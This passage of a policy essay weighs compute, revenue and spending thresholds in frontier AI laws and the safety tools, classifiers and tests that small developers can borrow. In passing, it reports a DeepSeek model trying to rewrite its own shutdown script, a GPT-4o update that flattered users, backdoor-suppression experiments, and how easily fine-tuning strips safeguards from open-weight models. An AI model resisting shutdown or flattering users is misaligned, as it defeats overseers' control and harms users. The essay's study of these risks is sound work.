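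These thresholds were the result of bargaining. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) reports that, to address opponents' concerns, the bill's sponsors raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, excluded models below the compute threshold and dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a developer by regulation, so changing the definition now takes a new law. Anthropic endorsed the bill in 2025 and praised its exemptions for startups and smaller companies.

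Rinehart estimated the cost of a draft of New York's RAISE Act that used a training-cost threshold. The amended act uses California's two thresholds instead. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Frontier developers with less revenue will have roughly the same duties as in California. To meet the 72-hour deadline, a company needs someone on call who can judge whether an incident is critical, and that person costs the same however many models the company has.

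Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect with New York's law at the start of 2027, has the same two tiers. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An annual audit, like the calendar rules in Anthropic's policy, favors companies with many releases. The revenue threshold therefore spares small developers more in Illinois than in California. Other states may follow, since CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts with the same core priorities.

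The EU's AI Act sets no revenue threshold for model developers. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must then test the model, including with adversarial attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It can try to persuade the Commission that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, based on evidence such as its test scores or its number of business users.

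In Europe, every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, even if the model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's guidelines use 10^23 FLOP as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose, so these duties apply to models trained with a thousandth of the compute of the smallest models California covers. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source license are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

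The Act's relief for small firms is mostly procedural. Its preamble calls for simpler ways for small and medium-sized companies to comply. For most violations outside the rules on general-purpose models, the Act also caps their fines at the lower of a fixed sum and a share of revenue, while the cap for larger companies is the higher of the two. But a startup with a model trained using more than 10^25 FLOP has the same basic duties as Google.

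| Law | Compute line | Company condition | Above the compute line only | Below the compute line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million revenue for heavier duties | Release reports, incident reports in 15 days, honesty, whistleblower rules | Nothing |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 FLOP | Same | Roughly as in California, with faster incident reports | Nothing |
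| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 FLOP | Same, with yearly audits from 2028 | Roughly as in California, no audit | Nothing |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | None | Full systemic-risk duties | Documentation, copyright policy, training-data summary |

### The dispute over a 10^25 line

Congress could replace the state definitions with a federal one. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Unlike the state laws, it includes a revenue threshold in its definition of a frontier developer, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out. A company with a huge model and little revenue is a frontier developer with light duties in California, but it would not be a frontier developer under the draft. The draft would also have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years.

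Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. Anthropic then began circulating its own bill, and Politico published the confidential text on October 16. Anthropic's bill would require outside evaluators to check developers' models. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Commerce could stop a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe.

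Safety advocates attacked the bill as too weak. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that, unlike the FRONTIER Act, the bill sets no standards or licensing for evaluators. He cites Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, who predicts that auditors will compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Such competition would make audits cheaper for small developers, mainly by making the audits worse.

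David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticized the bill from the other side, objecting to its compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as written it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He repeated the objection on November 30, after Amodei again asked Congress for legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he argued that the threshold is about 100 times below the leading models, that it would reach small firms and independent developers, and that richer companies could absorb the cost more easily.

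Sacks's ratio is about right. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates the training compute of a leading 2026 model at about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, 130 times the proposed threshold. A company could use one-hundredth as much compute and still train a covered model.

His conclusion about startups depends on whether compute is the only test. The framework that Anthropic published in June 2026, four months before the leak, also included a financial test. It covered models above 10^25 FLOP only if the developer earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* and Quartz (2026). A startup with a large model would be exempt if it fell below both financial thresholds.

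The leaked bill probably has the same revenue or spending test as the framework, but the reporting does not confirm this. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, called the draft a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*), and a translation would be unlikely to drop the main protection for small companies. However, Cimino also said that the draft left out some things Anthropic would like to see in law, and neither Hashim's account of the text nor EconoTimes' account of the objection mentions such a test.

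If the condition is there, Sacks is mostly wrong about startups. The condition is close to the limit he asked for, since it confines the rules to companies with the finances of a frontier developer. The rules would still cover a few heavily funded young companies. Cesar Fernandez, who leads Anthropic's work with state and local governments, told WIRED before the leak that it was hard to imagine a startup meeting a $500 million revenue threshold. WIRED wrote that a handful of promising startups might, because a competitive frontier model now takes billions of dollars. But a startup that can raise billions can pay for an audit. If the condition is missing, Sacks is right, and his argument gets stronger each year as computing gets cheaper.

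Anthropic's public reply did not address him directly. Cimino instead answered the safety advocates on preemption (the overriding of state law), blocking models and "risk thresholds" (the levels of harm that the draft took from California law). The company told lawmakers that its preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Cimino said the new version would make clearer that states keep a role in areas such as standards for evaluators. None of this would change which developers the bill covers. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic for the proposals in Amodei's later appeal.

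Neither side has stressed that preemption complicates Sacks's argument. Stanciuc reports that the draft bill would override state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. With the company condition, a startup that trained a model above 10^26 FLOP would have no federal duties and would probably lose most of its duties in California, New York and Illinois. The bill would then reduce compliance costs for the companies Sacks wants to protect. Without the condition, a developer whose largest model was trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP would go from no duties in those three states to the full set of federal duties.

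### Cheaper compute and better algorithms

A training compute threshold lets developers prepare, because they know roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts. Nobody has to test a model to find out whether the law applies. Compute also tracks ability fairly well among models from the same year, but not across years, because hardware and algorithms improve.

As hardware gets cheaper, smaller companies can afford training runs that cross a fixed compute threshold. Suppose a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A run of 10^25 FLOP then takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million, and a run of 10^26 costs about $140 million. Assuming the price of an operation falls 30 percent a year, the same runs would cost about $2.4 million and $24 million in five years.

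The lowest budget that a line can catch also sets the heaviest burden that it can impose. If the duties cost *K* and the smallest covered company has revenue or spending of *T*, no covered company pays more than *K*/*T*. For duties of $2 million a year, a figure chosen for illustration, and a company that makes one training run a year, the limits are:

| Line | Smallest covered company | Heaviest burden now | Heaviest burden in five years |
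|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP alone | $14 million training run | 14% | 85% |
| 10^26 FLOP alone | $140 million training run | 1.4% | 8.5% |
| $500 million revenue | $500 million revenue | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| $1 billion of AI research and development | $1 billion budget | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The compute rows exaggerate the burden, because a company spends more on a model than the price of its final training run. A model of 10^25 FLOP will also look small in 2031 and may need little testing. Still, a FLOP threshold comes closer to what ordinary startups can afford as training gets cheaper, while a dollar threshold changes little in real terms. At 3 percent inflation, $500 million loses about a quarter of its value in ten years. At the assumed rate, the cost of a given training run falls by a quarter in less than a year.

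Better algorithms cause the opposite error. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, then in just over two years a developer can match this year's 10^26 FLOP model with about 10^25 FLOP. The law would then exempt a model as capable as one it covers today. DeepSeek's V3, which competed with leading American models on its release in December 2024, used roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, which is below even the European threshold.

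SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier law, tried to address this problem. The version that *Thoughts on SB 1047* discusses covered a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP if its developer could expect it to match what a 10^26 FLOP model could do in 2024. Fixing the year kept the standard from rising with the technology. A developer could also claim an exemption by determining that its model could not cause massive harm and filing its reasoning with the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, arguing in part that its focus on the largest models could give the public false confidence while smaller, specialized models became just as dangerous.

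Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act defines a frontier model by what it can do, not by a fixed compute threshold, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. The bill would give the federal government access to such models for testing but would not require developers to get federal approval before releasing them.

Unlike any measure of size, a capability test targets the danger itself. But a developer may have to evaluate its model to learn whether the law covers it, so some of the cost falls on companies that turn out to be exempt. That cost would be trivial for a laboratory that already runs such evaluations, but a startup might have to build or buy them just for this purpose. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by presuming that models below some low level of compute are exempt.

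### Staying below the line and distilling from above it

Developers can avoid a compute threshold by training just below it. A company that planned a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP could cut it by about a sixth to stay under 10^26 and lose only a little performance. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the duties that the threshold triggers. In California, a startup that crosses 10^26 FLOP has to write a few short reports, and avoiding them is hardly worth a weaker model. In Europe, the full set of systemic-risk duties applies from 10^25 FLOP, so a small company has more reason to stay below the threshold.

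Few companies would hold down revenue to avoid coverage. A developer with $499 million in sales, just under California's threshold, would have to turn away customers to save a few million dollars in audits and paperwork. It might delay a contract from December to January, which would postpone coverage by a year because the law uses revenue from the previous calendar year. Splitting into two companies would not avoid coverage, since the law adds up the revenue of affiliates.

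Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, lets a developer stay under a compute threshold without losing sales. The student needs only a fraction of the teacher's training compute but can acquire much of its ability. New York's legislature tried to close this gap in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in 2025, which covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. California's definition of a frontier model has no such clause.

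The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, which includes some of the compute used in distillation but not the much larger amount used to train the teacher model. Under its guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training, so nearly every startup that fine-tunes an existing model avoids those duties.

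A large developer that distills its own model still counts as a large frontier developer because of the original model, so its framework, incident reporting and audit requirements continue, even if the distilled model doesn't need a release report. The law can more easily miss a separate small company that trains on a rival's outputs, because that company can have a capable model and still fall below any threshold for compute, revenue or spending.

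### Thresholds for whole companies

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal to base coverage mainly on the company instead of the model. A law could apply, for example, to any company whose total yearly spending on AI research and development, or on compute, passes a certain amount. The proposal would keep some rules for particular models and uses but focus mainly on frontier companies and their procedures.

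A spending threshold handles several hard cases better than a compute threshold. As chips get cheaper, a small company that spends the same amount stays below the threshold, even though its money buys more compute. A company also cannot avoid the threshold by training ten models of 9 × 10^25 FLOP instead of one larger one. A spending threshold also covers a laboratory that has billions from investors but nothing to sell, which a revenue threshold misses. Under SB 53, such a laboratory could train the most capable model in the world and owe the state little more than a release report.

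One drawback of a spending threshold is that companies can relabel spending on "AI research" more easily than revenue, for the same reasons that safety spending is hard to define. A startup that receives computing credits from a cloud company in exchange for shares may also report them differently from one that pays cash. The threshold would also need to exclude safety work, as Casper and colleagues propose.

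A test based on spending alone would also cover the wrong companies, such as a carmaker that might spend $1 billion a year on self-driving systems without training anything like a frontier language model. Anthropic's June framework avoids this by requiring a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, in addition to meeting the revenue or spending threshold. The low compute threshold does little harm to startups because the revenue or spending test already excludes them. It still excludes rich companies with small models, and it leaves some margin for better algorithms that let developers train capable models with less compute.

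Another possible measure is the number of users. A model statute by the policy writer Dean Ball sets one threshold at 25 million monthly users in the United States, averaged over a year and combined across affiliates. User numbers are a reasonable guide to a developer's income and to the reach of everyday harms. They don't show much about whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and a developer that releases its model's weights publicly can't reliably count its users.

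The type of threshold a law uses also affects which duties it can impose. A law that covers companies based on their total spending can regulate their security, internal use of models and risk management without waiting for them to release a model. The costs of these duties are mostly fixed.

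## Safety tools and tests that small developers can borrow or buy

A size threshold exempts a small company from the legal duties, but its model can still do harm, and its customers may still ask how the company tested it. A startup that wants to do safety work can do it for less, because governments, charities and large laboratories have already paid for a good share of the fixed cost *F* and give away what they built. They have done much less to reduce the per-release cost *R*.

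### Free evaluation software

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, in May 2024. Inspect gives a model a task and tools, scores the result and logs each step. Its companion library, Inspect Evals, held more than 200 ready-made tests by June 2026. UK AISI also published an Engineering Playbook that month on the systems that surround the tests, and British taxpayers paid for most of this work.

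Inspect saves even specialists the work of building their own software. Apollo Research, an evaluation organization, gave up its in-house framework after a three-month trial because Inspect had features that Apollo would have needed months to build. METR runs its evaluations on a platform that it built on top of Inspect. Both organizations evaluate models rather than develop them, though. Arcadia Impact maintains the library, and its funding request, *Inspect Evals*, lists the users as UK AISI, its American counterpart CAISI, METR, the research organization RAND and individual researchers. The list includes no startups that train models, so the savings for startups are plausible but undocumented.

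The software also covers only part of what a team needs. According to UK AISI, evaluators need somewhere to run untrusted code, a way to audit calls to model providers, and computers to host models, and every team that attempts serious evaluation builds much of this from scratch. The Playbook should shorten that work, but it already needs updating because UK AISI has changed the security of its own test environments since its testing incident. On October 1, UK AISI wrote that some of the security work remained. A startup that copied the June setup would have to revisit it.

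The library runs on very little money. Arcadia Impact asked UK AISI to fund three full-time staff for September to November 2025 but expected to receive £53,000, enough for about 1.2. Individual grantmakers then gave the $50,000 needed to reach three. At that rate, running the library with three staff would cost about £360,000 a year, roughly the salary The Future Society assumed for one specialist tester.

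When maintainers are short of time, users check the tests themselves. Researchers told Arcadia that they ran their own quality checks because they did not trust some of the tests. Some tests crashed, and others failed silently, for example when a model cheated and the scoring missed it. If a check costs *q* and *m* organizations each do it, they spend *mq* in total, but the maintainers could do it once for *q*.

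Anthropic paid for Petri, the other well-known free tool. In May 2026 the company released version 3.0 and handed the project to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit, so that rivals could trust the results. A startup therefore gets a current version of the tool that Anthropic has used on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Petri tests models for tendencies such as deception and flattery, but not for the ability to help build a weapon.

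Free testing software still costs money to run. A public leaderboard spent about $40,000 to test nine models on nine benchmarks for AI agents, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*. That is about $4,400 per model, which even a small startup could pay. But the cost of a single run varied by four orders of magnitude, so the average is a poor guide to the cost of any one test. UK AISI now offers optstop, a free tool that ends a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough. But the institute found that agents show more ability when given more compute, so a test that limits compute to save money may understate what a model can do.

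### Published test sets

*Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) refers to more than 200 known AI safety evaluations. Some are easy to start using but rely on broad categories such as "toxicity". Others let developers define their own rules but require them to write the test data first. Most tools are in English. Choosing among them takes judgment, and most AI development teams have no dedicated safety expert, according to the paper.

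The people who write these tests have doubts about them. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), based on interviews with five makers of safety benchmarks, found a tension between what they thought the benchmarks were for and how useful they thought the benchmarks were for evaluating deployed systems. The sample is small, but an earlier study of practitioners, which the paper cites, had similar findings.

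*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence on whether developers use the free tests. It scored the reports accompanying 186 model releases from 0 to 3 on how much detail they gave about bias, harmful content, privacy and four other topics. Google averaged 1.30, OpenAI 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51. Among smaller companies, Cohere averaged 1.00 and Mistral 0.32. Company size explains little of this variation. A lack of software hardly explains the gaps on bias and harmful content, since outside researchers were publishing detailed results on the same models. A nonprofit developer told the researchers that it lacked staff for the work. An interviewee from a company said that evaluations often run only if they support product adoption, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulator. The scores measure what developers published, so some may have tested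 more than they reported.

### Classifiers with someone else's policy

Open classifiers are the best bargain for a small developer. *TRACE* (2026) reports that Meta trained its first Llama Guard in 2023 on 13,997 examples and that YuFeng-XGuard, a 2026 classifier, was trained on 2.8 million. A startup can download either one instead of gathering and labeling its own training data.

A developer can also choose a small classifier. Qwen3Guard, a free classifier from Alibaba's Qwen team, comes in versions with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters and covers 119 languages and dialects. The smallest adds about 2 percent to the computation of a 27-billion-parameter model, compared with about 15 percent for the middle one. Using a small classifier removes much of the disadvantage that small models have when a separate classifier guards them.

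A downloaded safety classifier comes with its maker's content policy. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) includes a category called "Politically Sensitive Topics", defined as deliberate falsehoods about government actions, historical events or public figures. A startup outside China may not want to rely on a Chinese company's view of which statements about governments are false. The report also puts instructions for making weapons in the same category as depictions of violence, which is too coarse for a developer worried mainly about pathogens.

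Test scores in the Qwen3Guard report depend heavily on the policy for what counts as unsafe. Qwen3Guard marks some texts as "controversial", and the user decides whether to treat those as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The F1 score combines the share of unsafe texts that a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and 100 is perfect. The largest version scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode on one public test, but 68.8 and 81.3 on another, because the test makers drew the line between safe and unsafe in different places. The published average of 90.0, against 79.4 for Llama Guard 3, uses the better mode for each test. A startup cannot tell which mode is better for its own traffic until it has labeled examples of that traffic.

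Many classifiers enforce a policy that developers cannot change. According to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), the Llama Guard models use fixed lists of harms, first Meta's six categories and later the 13 of MLCommons, an industry consortium. When *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) changed the rules for judging images, Llama Guard 4 averaged 51 percent accuracy, about what a model would score by calling almost everything safe. GPT-5.4, a large general-purpose model, reached 68 percent but took nearly four times as long per image.

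OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a free classifier that reads the developer's written policy along with each text. It comes in two sizes, with 20 and 120 billion parameters. A startup can write a policy in a few days instead of collecting thousands of labeled examples. In a test that gave the model several policies at once and counted an answer as right only if it was right under all of them, the larger version scored 46.3 percent and GPT-5 scored 43.2 percent, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. OpenAI concedes that a dedicated classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, and that the model is slow and takes a lot of compute to run on everything. In some launches, OpenAI's internal version has taken as much as 16 percent of total compute. To use less compute,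 a startup could first screen texts with a tiny free classifier, as OpenAI does.

OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox also founded ROOST, a $27 million nonprofit that builds moderation software and policy templates that smaller platforms can build on. All of these classifiers work best for a developer that serves the model itself, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can switch off an outside filter, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

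Developers can rent a safety classifier instead of running their own. Large cloud companies sell content filters alongside the models they host, and OpenAI offers a hosted classifier through its Moderation API. Renting replaces a fixed cost with a fee for each use, which suits a company with little traffic. But the provider sets the categories, and *OpenGuardrails* (2025) rates OpenAI's service as unable to apply a customer's own policy and limited in the languages it supports.

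Customers also have to turn the safeguards on. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that platforms for building agents leave safeguards largely to the businesses that use them. Seven of the 13 agents for businesses had options for setting up guardrails but no documented containment, and nine of the 30 agents in the index had no documented guardrails. Documentation doesn't always match practice, but the gap is large for tools that cost so little to install.

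### Government tests and paid evaluators

Governments test models without charging the developer, but they concentrate on the strongest ones. UK AISI has published tests of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and has partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot got this free test of one of its model's most worrying abilities even though it had tied for last place in the Agent Index, with information on one of eight safety topics. A startup with a weaker model is unlikely to get this help, but it also needs it less.

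Private evaluators also prioritize large developers. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* links to evaluations that METR did with developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that METR spent three weeks on GPT-5 and that SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, had eight days with GPT-5.5. A team that spent three weeks on each model, one at a time, could test about 17 a year. Reuel and colleagues' collection, which is not exhaustive, contains 74 models from 2024 alone.

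A small developer would also lack the free API credits that a large one can offer for an investigation. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI supplied free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The same credits would cost a startup with a $20 million budget 2 percent of that budget, before salaries.

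Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe a market with few experts, confidential contracts negotiated one by one, and evaluators who depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. They want accredited auditors and standard contracts, which would help small buyers most, because a startup has no legal team to negotiate terms. Their concern for independence could also help small developers. Financial auditors treat a client that supplies 10 or 15 percent of their fees as a threat to independence, and an AI auditor could stay under such a limit more easily by taking on companies away from the frontier. California's legislature has passed a bill, SB 813, that would have the state certify independent verifiers by January 2028, so any help from certification is more than a year away.

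### Tests that have to stay secret

Some tests become useless or dangerous once they are public, so nobody can put them in a free library. Their questions and answers can leak into training data, and Brundage and colleagues point out that those in a biosecurity test may themselves be hazardous.

Even lending out a secret test is hard. An evaluator who tests a proprietary model over the internet sends the developer every question in readable form. The alternative is for the developer to hand over the model's weights, which almost never happens. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a trial, led by Andrew Trask of the organization OpenMined, of a method meant to keep both the questions and the weights secret. The trial used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the cheapest model in its family, so the method is not yet ready for routine use on a flagship model. Open-weight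 developers don't have this problem, because an evaluator can download the model and run secret questions on its own machines.

Good secret tests are also expensive. To find out whether a model can exploit software flaws that nobody has published, testers need unpublished flaws. One evaluator told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that each costs $50,000 to $100,000 on a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million. The tests also expire, because a flaw stops being secret when the software's maker repairs it.

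### Small copies of flagship models

In *Position*, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) propose requiring any laboratory that releases a frontier model to publish a small "analog" of it within one to three months. The analog would have 0.5 to 5 percent of the larger model's parameters, a closely matching design and the same training data, and would be distilled from the larger model. Outsiders could freely use it to research new safety methods and, if the findings carried over, make the larger model safer too.

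The large laboratories would pay. Upadhyay and colleagues put the cost of an analog with 8 billion parameters at $92,759:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Training | $70,053 |
| Distillation from the flagship | $12,290 |
| Safety training | $8,603 |
| Hosting for three years | $1,813 |

They estimate this at about 0.1 percent of a frontier model's training cost, or 0.2 percent with staff. That looks too low. As they acknowledge, scaling laws imply that cost rises in proportion to size when the data stay the same, so an analog would need 0.5 to 5 percent of the flagship's training compute. For a $100 million run, that is $500,000 to $5 million. They expect savings from shared infrastructure, but sharing it does not reduce the number of operations. Even $5 million would be a small expense for a frontier laboratory.

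The more serious doubt is whether findings from small models carry over to much larger ones. In one experiment that Upadhyay and colleagues cite, researchers planted a hidden bad behavior in a model with half a billion parameters and found an adjustment to its activations that suppressed it. They adapted the adjustment to models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and the behavior fell from nearly 100 percent of triggered cases to under 5 percent. Another team transferred similar adjustments from a model with 1 billion parameters to one with 8 billion. The larger models in these experiments were at most eight times the size of the smaller ones, but the proposal relies on transfer to models 20 to 200 times larger. Upadhyay and colleagues accept that some behaviors may appear only in the largest models.

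Laboratories could also object that an analog would expose trade secrets, help people develop attacks on the flagship, or take away customers. The proposal addresses these objections with the size cap, the delay and a security review before release. It also cites Meta's report that publishing its Llama models caused no measurable loss of API revenue, but Meta earns its money from advertising and had little such revenue to lose.

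A startup can't learn anything about its own model from an analog of Claude, so it would benefit only indirectly, through the methods and tools other people develop on the analogs. The case for a mandate has also weakened since 2025, because researchers can now study strong open-weight models. UK AISI found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hack about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

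### How much of *F* and *R* remains

The next table uses the earlier example of a startup with a €20 million budget. It divides the fixed cost into invented parts and accounts for what a startup can borrow in 2026.

| | Builds everything | Borrows, needs secret tests | Borrows, model too weak to need them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation software and setup | €3 million | €0.4 million | €0.4 million |
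| General test sets | €2 million | €0.1 million | €0.1 million |
| Classifier | €2 million | €0.3 million | €0.3 million |
| Secret tests of dangerous abilities | €3 million | €3 million | None |
| **Fixed cost *F*** | **€10 million** | **€3.8 million** | **€0.8 million** |
| **Per-release cost *R*** | **€2 million** | **€2 million** | **€2 million** |
| Safety burden | 60% | 29% | 14% |

Borrowing cuts *F* by about 60 percent for a startup whose model may be dangerous and by more than 90 percent for one whose model is not dangerous. The earlier example assumed a fixed cost of €1 million after borrowing, which fits only the second case.

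*R* stays the same, and in the last column it makes up 71 percent of what the startup still pays. A weak model would need less testing than the table assumes, but borrowed tools add some work. Inspect Evals depends on other software, and Arcadia Impact reports that an update to that software can break a test or change its results unnoticed, so a careful developer checks its borrowed tests again before each release. Most of the rest of *R* is staff time. UK AISI has released a free tool called Transect that helps evaluators follow what an agent did and decide which parts to read closely, which should save some hours. Fixing the problems evaluators find requires more training and another round of tests, and the startup pays for both.

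## Safety costs for developers of open-weight models

Publishing a model's weights removes the developer's cost per use (*v* in the burden formula) and the need to guard the weights against theft. But the developer also gives up every safeguard that works while the model is in use, so it has to pay for protection before release.

### What the developer gives up

Once other people run an open-weight model, its developer cannot keep filters in place, see what users do, close their accounts or withdraw a faulty release. In their survey of open-weight safety, Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models. When outsiders found in April 2025 that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI returned to the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. A developer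 can publish a corrected model, but it helps only those who install it.

A DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of tests without the provider's filters and in 12 percent with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). A company that downloads the model runs it unfiltered unless it adds its own filters.

The remaining safety work moves to whoever hosts the model. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) expect distribution platforms and the businesses that run the models to take over identity checks and usage monitoring. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organization, and Z.AI, the laboratory behind the GLM models, jointly produced the framework. Each host has to set up its own monitoring, whereas a developer serving all the users itself would do so only once. Free classifiers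 make this cheaper, but a host that wants to misuse the model will not spend anything on monitoring.

Exchanging monitoring costs, which grow with a developer's customers, for fixed costs before release suits large developers better than small ones. In the earlier example, a laboratory with a €1 billion budget and a startup with €20 million each spent 40 percent on answering queries, and monitoring was proportionally the same burden for both. If both publish their weights, stop hosting and pay €1 million for extra work before release, that cost is less than 0.2 percent of the laboratory's remaining €600 million but about 8 percent of the startup's remaining €12 million.

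Developers that both host their models and release the weights pay the safety costs of each. DeepSeek offers its models through its website and API and for download, and a policy it published on December 3, 2026 requires a separate approval for each channel.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can remove dangerous material from a model's training text before training starts. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by filtering out biology text that could help someone make a weapon. The filtered models kept their general abilities and scored low on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats. The scores stayed low through as many as 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (a step is one update to the weights).

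Casper and colleagues report that the filtering took less than 1 percent of the compute used to train the model. At that rate, it would cost less than $1 million on a $100 million training run and less than $50,000 on a $5 million run. Unlike most safety costs, it is about the same burden for a startup as for a large laboratory, because it rises with the size of the run.

The risk of filtering is less evenly shared. A developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that its data filter failed, and may then have to train again from the beginning, which a startup that can afford only one run can't do. A startup that builds on someone else's open-weight model can't filter the original training data, because the model has already learned from it.

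Results also vary with the subject and the method. OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss, with little effect. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best on whole scientific fields and poorly on niche topics or general tendencies, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests. Nobody knows how well it would work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed many harmless documents. A model that never learned about a dangerous subject can still answer questions about it if the user supplies a textbook or a scientific paper.

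### Training the model to resist modification

Developers can also train a finished model to make its safeguards harder for outsiders to remove. Researchers who develop these methods often report that their models withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of hostile examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of models, the best resist for several hundred training steps. An attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to overcome even a defense that lasted thousands of steps.

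Longer-lasting defenses tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency, a performance tax in Leike's sense that would affect every honest user. Tse and colleagues describe an alternative in which the developer confines selected abilities to separate modules during training and leaves those modules out of the release, but researchers have shown this only at small scale.

Casper and colleagues argue that private developers have little reason to pay for this research because the investment is risky and the reward is limited. A company that succeeded would also share the benefit with everyone its model might otherwise have harmed, most of whom are not its customers.

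### Testing a model without its safeguards

If users can remove a model's safeguards, its developer needs to know what the model can do without them. OpenAI has published the most thorough assessment of this kind. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, it trained copies of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The biology training used tasks related to creating biological threats and gave the model a web browser, and the hacking training used practice contests.

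The altered copies did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" risk level in both fields. They may have been slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model on a test of practical biology knowledge. Other leading open-weight models did about as well, and the best models were within five points of the estimated score of human experts. With scores this close, the test is weak evidence that one model is safer than another.

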